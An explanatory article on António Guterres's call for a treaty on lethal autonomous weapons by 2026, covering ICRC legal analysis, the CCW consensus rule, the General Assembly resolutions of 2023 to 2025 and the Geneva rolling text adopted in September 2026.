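# António Guterres's call for a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026

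## What Guterres asked states to do

In July 2023 António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, recommended that governments conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The treaty would ban weapons that kill without human control and set rules for other autonomous weapons. Guterres repeated the request that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), and they renewed it in August 2026. By then diplomats had been discussing such weapons in Geneva for twelve years without starting to negotiate a treaty.

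### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention after someone activates it. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed, and the weapon compares the readings with a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon will probably not know which object will trigger it, or exactly where and when.

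Many warships carry autonomous defensive systems that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down while a sailor watches and can intervene. The ICRC notes that such air defences generally run on simple rule-based software, so a weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence (AI). By the same definition, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon. Even an advanced remotely piloted drone is not one, because a crew on the ground watches through its cameras and decides on each shot. The MQ-9 Reaper is such a drone, although *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, UN News' report of the 2023 appeal, carried a photograph of one. Some weapons can operate either under remote control or autonomously, which makes the distinction less clear in practice.

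International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs autonomous weapons. Mines are the only ones it mentions by name, but its rules apply whatever the technology. Fighters must distinguish civilians from combatants and spare combatants who are wounded or surrendering. They must not launch attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and they must take precautions to limit that harm. The law also bans any weapon that by its nature cannot be directed at a specific military target.

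The difficulty is that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge at activation, whereas a soldier with a rifle judges at the moment of firing. In the ICRC's reading, the user has to ensure that every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period in which it is active, would be lawful. That is feasible against missiles at sea, since a missile remains a lawful target from one minute to the next. It is harder with people, who may not remain lawful targets. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, said in UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls* that a combatant may surrender, or civilians may walk into the area, after activation. So far, according to the ICRC, armed forces use most autonomous weapons where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. But the ICRC also sees military interest in loosening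 the limits on where such weapons operate and what they attack.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), explains that the convention itself contains only general provisions, including the procedure for adding to it. The bans and restrictions are in five protocols, add-on treaties that deal with particular kinds of weapon and bind only the states that accept them. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention, but 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers and 99 to the one on explosives left behind after fighting.

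Any party may propose a further protocol. Supporters of new rules cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as their model because states agreed to it before anyone had used such lasers in war, and the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* argues that the same "can and must be done" again. The parallel is limited because blinding lasers were one narrow type of device that armed forces did not yet rely on, whereas navies have long relied on autonomous missile defences.

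CCW parties decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that this requires only the absence of a formal objection, which is less than unanimous agreement. A state can let through a text it dislikes, but one objection is enough to stop a text. In their assessment, the rule has helped to keep militarily significant states in the negotiations but has made substantive progress difficult. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) reports that a few countries prevented any progress on autonomous weapons at the 2021 Review Conference, one of the meetings that CCW parties hold about every five years to review the treaty and decide on further work.

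States have bypassed a consensus rule before. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at its final negotiating conference, so its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. But a treaty adopted over a state's objection does not bind that state unless it joins.

Guterres has no vote in any of these bodies. A Secretary-General runs the UN's staff, advises governments and can embarrass them in public. He is also the depositary for the CCW, the official who receives the documents by which states join. Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN disarmament office, presented the 2026 appeal to journalists. According to the briefing summary from UN Geneva (2026), she told them that states were the main decision-makers and would decide what any treaty contained.

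### From a moral claim to a date

Guterres first made a moral claim in *Machines Capable of Taking Lives without Human Involvement Are Unacceptable*, his March 2019 address to the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts. The group consists of state delegations and works on what UN talks call lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), a term whose exact definition is under negotiation. Guterres told the delegates that machines with "the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement" were politically unacceptable and morally repugnant, and that international law should prohibit them. He added that he knew of no state or armed force in favour of fully autonomous weapons with the power to take human life.

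The delegates disagreed about how to restrict lethal autonomous weapons, and Guterres did not take sides. He observed that some thought new law was necessary while others preferred political measures and guidelines, and he left it to them to "narrow these differences". He expressed confidence that the CCW could do this but did not name a date.

Four years later, in *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), a United Nations policy brief for governments preparing the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future, Guterres repeated the sentence about machines and lives almost word for word. He also recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one rather than a declaration or guidelines. The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian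 law, and it would "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems".

The "and" in the first half can be read in two ways. On the most natural reading, the ban covers only weapons that both operate without human oversight and cannot be used lawfully. A system without oversight that a commander could still use lawfully would be regulated instead. Such a ban would add little to the substance of the law, which already forbids weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but it would give states an agreed answer on which weapons those are. If Guterres meant two separate categories, the ban would be far wider. The brief leaves this open, and negotiators would have had to settle it.

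Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the "unprecedented timeline". In *UN Secretary-General calls for new international law*, it counted some 90 states in favour of a legal instrument at the time and blamed a minority of militarised states for blocking talks on one. Guterres had consulted governments before writing, and thirty-three sent written submissions. Eleven of them, including China, France and Russia, brought up autonomous weapons or the military use of new technology, though doing so is not the same as supporting a treaty.

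### The joint appeal of October 2023

On 5 October 2023 Guterres took the call to a wider public with Spoljaric of the ICRC, whose role in promoting humanitarian law and protecting people in war gave it legal weight. *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General* first warns that weapons that seem to reduce the risk to soldiers and civilians may make governments more willing to fight, and that conflicts may escalate unintentionally.

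Their central premise is that humans must keep control over decisions of life and death. They regard the "autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral line. Even a machine that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would cross it, so evidence of better accuracy, which defenders of the technology often promise, cannot answer this part of the argument.

The appeal's most specific demand is a prohibition on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict. Guterres and Spoljaric give the example of weapons controlled by machine learning, which they describe as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". This description is imprecise, because engineers can freeze a trained model before installing it in a weapon. The model will not rewrite itself after that, though its behaviour may still surprise them.

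The ICRC's later legal analysis is more careful than the joint appeal, and its narrower claim is considerably easier to defend. It separates weapons whose functioning changes after activation from weapons that are merely opaque, and treats swarms with emergent behaviour as another problem. Its test is whether the human user can understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do. In the ICRC's view, a weapon that fails this test is indiscriminate by nature and therefore already illegal. Some uses of machine learning might pass.

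Guterres and Spoljaric propose limits on all remaining autonomous weapons, covering where, when and for how long forces use them, the types of target and the scale of force. They would also require that people be able to supervise the weapons effectively, intervene in time and switch them off. Diplomats call this combination of bans on some weapons and restrictions on the rest the "two-tier approach".

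The restrictions are needed because a commander has to judge strikes in advance, and can vouch for every possible strike only if there are few of them. Each limit reduces the number. Civilians are less likely to arrive during an hour of activity than during a week. A radar installation is a military target by nature, but a house is one only while fighters are using it, and a general target profile is badly suited to telling whether they are. The ICRC therefore wants limits on the types of target as well as on time and area, and wants forces to use autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

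Guterres and Spoljaric accept that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, but they argue that without a specific agreement, states "can hold different views" about how its general rules apply. The ICRC's paper gives an example. The rules on distinction and proportionality apply to each "attack", but states can disagree about whether an autonomous weapon that strikes five times after one activation has carried out one attack or five. They can also disagree about whether an attack begins when a human activates the weapon or when an object triggers it. The ICRC holds that each engagement is an attack and that it begins at activation, which puts the duty on the human at the only moment when a human is involved. It acknowledges that others disagree, and a state that adopts an interpretation that suits it better breaks no agreed rule.

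A government that prefers guidelines could reply that states might agree on an interpretation without a treaty. That is a fair answer to the interpretive gap, but a weaker answer to the case for banning weapons that target people. The ICRC compares these weapons to anti-personnel mines, which armed forces could in theory use lawfully but overwhelmingly have not. It argues that a prohibition therefore protects people better than rules about careful use.

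### What changed in August 2026

Guterres raised the subject again in a 2024 report to the General Assembly and a speech in May 2025, and on 25 August 2026 he and Spoljaric issued a second joint appeal. They wrote that their "fundamental concerns remain unchanged", that the risks had grown, and that the world was now "dangerously close" to crossing the moral line they had described in 2023. They again cited the alarm of the people who build the technology and asked for a legally binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions.

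The second appeal was more urgent than the first but less detailed. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that a race towards greater autonomy was well under way and that the gap between technology and regulation was widening. They also wrote more about accountability, warning that responsibility for errors and breaches would become harder to establish. They dropped the sentence about machine learning and the list of limits on time, place and targets, and instead directed states to a specific forum. In 2023 they had mentioned the Human Rights Council, the CCW and the General Assembly without choosing among them. Now they called the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, due that November, the "clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate.

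The timetable changed most. In 2023 Guterres and Spoljaric had asked governments to finish negotiating the treaty by 2026. With four months of 2026 left, they wrote that "negotiations must begin now" and did not restate the old date. At the launch, Régimbal said that states would decide on the timeline themselves and that a treaty was unlikely to happen overnight.

### Which weapons, and by when

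The July 2023 recommendation and the October appeal both called for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Gisel repeated in August 2026 that the ICRC wanted to prohibit two categories, unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. A ship's missile defence belongs to neither if its users can predict what it will do. Reports often misstate this scope. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) described the 2023 appeal as a call to ban autonomous weapon systems by 2026, without qualification. Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) correctly reported that the appeal "stops short of calling for a blanket ban".

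Guterres has contributed to the confusion himself. His 2023 brief puts the two-part recommendation under the heading "Prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems". *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (Larson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he said of machines that select a target and take a life without human control that "it must be banned by international law". Taken alone, that sounds like a call to ban every lethal autonomous weapon. When he speaks outside the formal texts, he tends to give the first half of his proposal and leave out the second.

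The other mistake, found in some press reports, is to give 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, when it is the deadline for concluding them. The error may have arisen because Guterres made both requests in the same October 2023 sentence, asking leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". The July brief mentions only concluding an instrument. In the recommendation just before it, on weapons in outer space, Guterres asked for less. He wanted states to develop norms first and then to "launch negotiations on a treaty", and he set no date.

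Meeting the deadline would have produced only an agreed text. Each state would still have had to join it, and the CCW, adopted in 1980, did not enter into force until 1983.

### What the two organisations had confirmed

By August 2026 the ICRC was stating as fact that armed forces use autonomous weapons on the battlefield. Gisel told reporters this and added that the weapons were being used in a broader range of settings. He said ship defences and similar systems had long been in use and had caused casualties among combatants. According to UN Geneva's summary, there was still no confirmed evidence that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon to target human beings, although Gisel thought events were heading toward such use. Neither Gisel nor Régimbal could comment when a journalist asked about a reported case in Ukraine in which an AI-guided weapon had allegedly killed three civilians.

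Other accounts from that summer blur the distinction, either understating or overstating the use of autonomous weapons. The Associated Press reported that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed battlefield use, which is true of weapons that hunt people but not of autonomous weapons in general. BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026) quotes Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, as saying in June that the UN had long warned against lethal autonomous weapons and that "this reality is now upon us". He was speaking about the rapid spread of drones in warfare, many of which have a human pilot. AsiaOne's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) is more exact, reporting AI-assisted but only semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan, Gaza, Iran and the Gulf.

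Even Gisel's careful statement is true only if "fully autonomous" is read narrowly. The ICRC's own definition of an autonomous weapon includes anti-personnel mines, which have been killing people for generations. He presumably meant newer systems that can pick out a person and attack.

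## The General Assembly resolutions, 2023 to 2026

Governments first voted on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly on 1 November 2023, less than four weeks after Guterres and Spoljaric's joint appeal, and have voted on them every autumn since. Large majorities approved all three resolutions from 2023 to 2025, but none of them opened negotiations on the treaty Guterres wanted.

### From draft to resolution

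A group of states, called the sponsors, starts a resolution by submitting a draft to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, where all 193 UN members have a seat. The draft of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) had 21 sponsors, including Austria, when they submitted it in mid-October, and 31 when the committee voted on 6 November. Any member can demand a vote on the whole text or on single paragraphs. The committee recommends the drafts it approves to the full Assembly, where the same governments vote again some weeks later. A majority is enough, and no state has a veto.

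The result does not bind any government, but the Assembly can instruct the UN's own staff. Here it used that power to commission a report and convene a meeting. Such requests appear in the numbered operative paragraphs at the end of a resolution, after a preamble that gives the reasons for them.

| Resolution | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Against in the full Assembly |
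|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 draft | 163 in favour | No count available by 5 December 2026 | |

The full Assembly had begun considering the committee's drafts by 4 December 2026. On that day, CGTN's *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026) reported in Korean that one of them, a Chinese draft on the peaceful use of technology, had passed.

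Between 2023 and 2025, the number of states voting in favour fell from 164 to 156 in the committee and rose from 152 to 164 in the Assembly, so comparing a committee vote with an Assembly vote can give a misleading trend. Much of the change was due to attendance. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the increase in December 2024 to yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. In all six complete counts, between 90 and 93 per cent of the states voting were in favour.

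### What the Assembly asked for

In 2023 the Assembly stressed the "urgent need" to address the problems autonomous weapons raise, asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views and put the subject on its agenda for the following year. In *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, Stop Killer Robots welcomed the resolution as a step forward but regretted that it did not call for negotiations.

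In 2024 the Assembly added two days of informal consultations in New York in 2025 to discuss the report. The sponsors wrote that the consultations should be "in full complementarity" with the expert group's work in Geneva and should help it fulfil its mandate. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, a small number of highly militarised states had demanded changes that greatly reduced the scope of the resolution.

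The 2025 resolution came closest to mentioning a treaty as a goal. The Assembly called on the parties to the CCW to work towards completing the expert group's draft elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". But it scheduled no further consultations in New York and only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", without specifying their form. It left the next decision to the CCW, which decides by consensus.

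The preamble also changed. In 2024 it noted the Secretary-General's repeated calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding instrument. In 2025, with little more than a year left before his deadline, the preamble as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* noted calls to "commence" them and cited a remark by Guterres that the CCW's work was moving in the right direction.

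Before the 2026 session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to declare in the First Committee that they intended to start negotiating urgently. It announced the result under the title *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, which mentions only support for a resolution. A vote to open treaty talks would have been the campaign's biggest success in more than a decade, and it would hardly have left that out of the title. The 2026 text therefore probably stops short of opening negotiations too.

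### The report and the New York consultations

The Secretary-General's report appeared in August 2024. The Assembly had asked for the views of governments, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, by the treaty campaigner writing as spoileralerts, summarises the report's conclusions. Guterres found that existing mechanisms could not deal with a subject that touches the UN Charter, the law of armed conflict, human rights law and criminal law at once. States had discussed autonomous weapons in many bodies, but most had restricted membership or a narrow remit. He encouraged the General Assembly, as the most inclusive body, to take up the issues in parallel with the existing discussions. He also repeated that states should conclude a binding instrument by 2026 and warned that time was running out.

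The suggestion of parallel work was the contentious part. The United States had told the First Committee a year earlier that it would not support a parallel process, and Russia had objected to any move out of Geneva. The consultations were a compromise between Guterres's suggestion and those objections. They gave the Assembly its own meeting on autonomous weapons, but the meeting had no power to negotiate or decide anything.

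The informal consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. Every UN member could take part, whereas about a third have not joined the CCW. States outside the convention can follow the Geneva talks as observers but have no say in the parties' decisions. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* lists Guterres and Spoljaric among the opening speakers, and Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. The expert group's chair briefed delegates on the Geneva talks. Delegates then discussed the Secretary-General's report and the legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions.

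Stop Killer Robots liked this agenda because it covered ethics and human rights, which are not the main focus in Geneva. Some governments disliked it for the same reason. When the committee voted in 2023, Russia complained of an undue focus on human rights and ethics, and Iran said that human rights did not belong in the text. Ninety-six states attended, about half the UN's membership. Some states without a vote in Geneva stayed away, although they were free to attend.

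### The United States moves from yes to no

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, and the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) records its long explanation. The US delegate thought the Secretary-General's report could help the Geneva group if it was balanced. But she said the time was not right to begin negotiating a binding instrument, and that the CCW was the right forum because diplomats, soldiers, lawyers and engineers all contribute there. The United States preferred draft articles it had submitted in Geneva with six allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea. These would clarify how the existing law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, which the United States thought was necessary before anyone could responsibly negotiate a treaty.

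Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) does not list the United States among the opponents or abstainers in the 2024 vote, so the United States either supported the resolution again or did not vote. In 2025 it voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

The United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, and gave its plainest reasoning of the session in explaining that vote. In its *Explanation of vote*, the delegation told the committee that the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned of a regime that would place a critical technology and American forces under centralised control, and called any attempt to determine the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of sovereignty.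 It was willing to discuss military AI with other countries, but outside the UN. The statement does not mention the autonomous weapons draft, though such a broad objection would plainly cover it.

The resolution had also changed, since the Assembly now referred to future negotiations, which Washington had already considered premature in 2023. The change of administration probably mattered more, since the United States also opposed the military AI resolution, which asked for little beyond informal exchanges in Geneva. The United States then skipped those exchanges in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

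Russia's position has not changed. In 2023 its delegate argued that autonomous weapons can perform tasks more efficiently than human operators and reduce the likelihood of error, and said the sponsors had left this out. Russia held that existing law fully applies and needs no updating, and it opposed both a treaty and a moratorium. In the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024), Russia again said it voted no because it saw an unacceptable goal behind the text.

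Other states have changed their votes. India voted against in 2023, abstained in 2024, and in 2025 did neither. Israel moved from abstaining to voting against. Ukraine, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024 but not in 2025, perhaps because the sponsors had dropped the New York consultations. China abstained in both years.

### What a yes vote means

In 2023 the United States voted for the resolution but, in the same speech in which it expressed support, declined to negotiate a treaty. Other governments could also vote yes without committing to negotiate one, because the Assembly was asking only for a report, a meeting or more work in Geneva.

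The separate votes on paragraphs measure support for a treaty somewhat better. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, the full Assembly passed the paragraph on future negotiations by 138 votes to 5, with 14 abstentions, and the one that merely noted Guterres's calls by 140 to 3, also with 14 abstentions. The resolution as a whole received 164 votes, but the gap of 26 overstates the dissent because 20 fewer states voted on the negotiations paragraph. A fairer comparison is the unopposed paragraph in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. It received 147 votes, only nine more than the paragraph on negotiations. Most governments were evidently comfortable with negotiations at some unspecified future date.

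Fewer states have said they want the result to be binding. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* puts the number at 98 in November 2026, compared with 163 in that autumn's committee vote. In September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted just over 70 that accepted the Geneva draft as a basis for negotiating. These are campaigners' tallies of public statements, and a government that has said nothing may still favour a treaty. But they are better estimates than 163 of how many states would negotiate one.

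Support for the resolutions looks weaker when measured by sponsorship than by votes. Sponsoring takes more commitment than voting yes, because a sponsor puts its name to the text and helps to defend it. According to lists published by Stop Killer Robots, 43 states sponsored the resolution in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 31 in 2025. Fifteen of the 2023 sponsors were NATO members, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but only three NATO members sponsored in 2024 and only Belgium did in 2025. Most of those that stopped sponsoring kept voting yes, or at least did not oppose or abstain. Still, NATO members had largely stopped leading the effort by the time the Assembly first mentioned future negotiations.

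### Whether the Assembly should write the rules

Campaigners want a treaty process in a forum that is "accessible to all and blockable by none", as Stop Killer Robots puts it. The General Assembly fits that description, and states can discuss issues beyond the law of armed conflict there. The blogger spoileralerts argues that the CCW cannot produce any agreement under its consensus rule while relations between the major powers are so poor. On this view, keeping the talks in the CCW amounts to letting armed forces develop and use the weapons.

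The Assembly's record on autonomous weapons does not fully support the campaigners. Stop Killer Robots cites the weakening of the 2024 text as proof that the subject needs a forum where no state can block progress. But the text was weakened in the Assembly, where the militarised states could not have stopped the resolution. The sponsors gave way, presumably because they wanted to win a large majority and avoid conflict with the Geneva group, and they would face the same temptation in treaty talks under Assembly rules.

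The standard reply to the campaigners is that rules made without the main military powers will not restrain them. Russia made a version of this argument in 2023, noting that all the key states researching such weapons take part in the Geneva group. Two treaties that came out of Assembly votes provide good evidence for the worry. Ten years after the Assembly approved the Arms Trade Treaty, Cuba told the First Committee that states had adopted it prematurely and without an international consensus, and both Cuba and India abstained on the annual resolution supporting it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, none of which has nuclear weapons.

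India's position on landmines illustrates the trade-off. India, with its large army, has stayed out of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines, which states negotiated outside the UN. But it has accepted the CCW's less demanding protocol on mines. Its delegate told the committee in 2023 that India had fulfilled its obligations under that protocol and had, for instance, stopped making mines that detectors cannot find.

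That argument favours Geneva only if Geneva can produce rules. Russia called the expert group the "only and best forum" in the same speech in which it rejected any binding instrument, and a state that does not want a treaty loses nothing by praising a forum where it can block one. An Assembly treaty would probably not bind Russia or the United States, but neither would a CCW protocol that they blocked. The better case for the Assembly is that a treaty could bind the many other states that buy, build or host such weapons, if they joined. About 98 of the UN's members say they want one.

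## The rules drafted in Geneva, 2024 to September 2026

The parties to the CCW first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013. They held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then created the expert group, which began work in 2017. At the August 2018 session, 88 states talked until 1.15 in the morning of an unplanned sixth day, but according to UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots*, their only recommendation was to keep exploring "options for an outcome". The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In May 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, it agreed that states should limit the types of targets these weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations.

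### The mandate and the rolling text

In November 2023 the parties instructed the group to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument. The group had to agree on them by consensus and work "without prejudging its nature", meaning the nature of the instrument. The word "formulate" allowed delegates to draft rules rather than only explore options, but just as "elements", the components of a possible agreement. Because the group had to work by consensus, any party could veto any sentence. In the final week, France and Portugal both reminded colleagues that the group was not negotiating a treaty.

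The phrase "without prejudging its nature" left open whether the rules would be binding, so states that opposed a treaty could take part. It also constrained the wording. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September 2026, records the chair explaining that he had deleted one paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. The mandate also covered "other possible measures", which could be purely voluntary. The chair told delegates "nothing less, but also nothing more" as he opened the last session, according to another United Nations (2026) transcript.

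The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined states' proposals into a single draft in 2024, called the rolling text, and kept revising it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists versions from November 2024 and May 2025, and UNODA (2026) lists two more from December 2025 and June 2026. Delegates had thirty days of formal meetings over three years, plus informal consultations. They worked on the understanding that no part of the text had consensus until the whole text did, so no state was committed to any line before then.

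The group adopted the result in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date is 4 September because In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom in which a meeting that overruns formally remains on its last day.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still qualifies if a human has set the parameters of its targets. It also qualifies if a particular use kills nobody, so the word "lethal" barely narrows the definition, which includes even a weapon that only destroys radars.

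The adopted definition depends on what a weapon "is capable of". According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch read out the understanding behind it hours before adoption: a weapon's intended purpose and primary function are irrelevant, and the group had considered and declined proposals to make them the test. Under such a test, a government could have exempted a weapon by describing it as mainly remote-controlled.

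He also distinguished weapons by how their targets are chosen. A weapon apparently falls outside the definition if the people planning the attack have picked out a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. It falls inside if they name only a class of targets and the weapon works out which objects to hit.

Stop Killer Robots (2025) had argued for a broad definition, so that later bans and duties would cover the whole range of autonomous weapons. The United States, which took the opposite side in most of these arguments, was also pleased with the result and called it flexible and clear. Both could accept the definition partly because it bans nothing by itself and the group kept the right to change it.

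### Bans, limits and human control

The December text banned the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. A separate clause banned use where the weapons' effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the adopted text keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. But it omits the clause on unpredictable effects. Brazil complained that the omitted clause reflected existing law, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week after adoption.

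France and Spain told the same meeting that the two-tier approach remained, while Cuba regretted its absence. The two-tier structure does remain, but the banned category now contains little beyond weapons that were already illegal.

Neither the December text nor the adopted one bans weapons that target people. The December text barred attacks on civilians, which humanitarian law already prohibits, and advised states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that nonbinding advice would have ruled out targeting combatants too. In a working paper for the last session, the ICRC (2026) again asked for a ban on weapons that target people, and for targets to be limited to objects that are military by nature. After adoption, its delegate listed the ban among the issues that treaty negotiations should resolve. Russia still opposes any new restrictions, including such a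 ban.

For all other autonomous weapons, the December text advised limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It also advised a defined perimeter and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. Norway's delegate said the adopted list contained only some of the measures relevant to human control. The ICRC thought the group had restated general principles when developers and users needed specific operational guidance. Maat for Peace, a non-governmental organisation, asked for "precise operational constraints" on time, area and target type, which suggests that the adopted text has none. The group's position on these limits had probably changed little since May 2023.

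The wording on human control caused more trouble. Campaigners want "meaningful human control". The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the adopted wording is "control and human judgment". The December phrase naturally means that both the judgement and the control are human, but the new one can be read as requiring only the judgment to be human, so a state could argue that a software limit on where the weapon flies counts as control. Italy's delegate said that people may exercise judgement and control directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia accepts human control in principle but wants each state to choose its form and methods.

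In both versions, the purpose of human control is to keep the use of the weapon lawful. Guterres and Spoljaric object to machines killing people even when the killing is lawful. A government that believed its software followed humanitarian law better than soldiers do could use the Geneva reasoning, but not Guterres and Spoljaric's, to justify less and less human involvement.

The adopted text also requires states to review new weapons for legality, though Turkey insisted that each state does so only under its own existing obligations. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had urged making all the listed safeguards around these reviews binding. Delegates agreed that states and individuals cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine, but did not settle which person is responsible for a mistake.

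### What disappeared, and who removed it

| Provision | In the December 2025 text? | When it disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer unlawful systems | Yes | By 3 September 2026, removed by the chair |
| Ban on use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | Before adoption |
| Applying the rules to design and development | Yes | Before adoption |
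| Compliance with international law generally, not only the law of armed conflict | Yes | Before adoption |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Yes | Final session |
| Legal review after significant modifications | Yes | Final session |
| No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself | Yes | Probably the last evening |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | No, but in the June 2026 text | Final session |

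Brazil's delegate said that predictability, reliability and traceability had appeared in every earlier version of the rolling text. The December version doesn't include them, so the chair must have added or restored them by June. The clause on changes to the mission stayed in the text longer than most. Turkey was still recording its interpretation of that clause a few hours before adoption, but France and Norway later listed such limits among the omissions.

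Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on cuts. In Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, the head of Stop Killer Robots, makes a similar accusation against the two countries and their allies. The most detailed account is a Washington Post report, summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the document on the last day, behind closed doors and with the UN's cameras off. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds that one participant called the process "a death of a thousand cuts" and that smaller delegations struggled to respond.

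The Post relied on documents and three anonymous sources, and neither government commented. But Austria's delegate said openly that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, so the charge against the two governments is credible. The evidence against their allies is weaker. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, lists India and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations, but that doesn't show they cut this text. Before the last day, in den Bosch himself had dropped the clause on making and transferring weapons, to the regret of Austria, Belgium and Brazil.

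The Post's account of one deletion is hard to take literally. It reported that the two delegations removed a requirement that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The December text had only a milder rule, that a human should assess the legal obligations involved. A rule requiring human approval of every target would have outlawed every weapon the definition covers, and the United States and Russia are unlikely to have left such a rule in the text until the final day.

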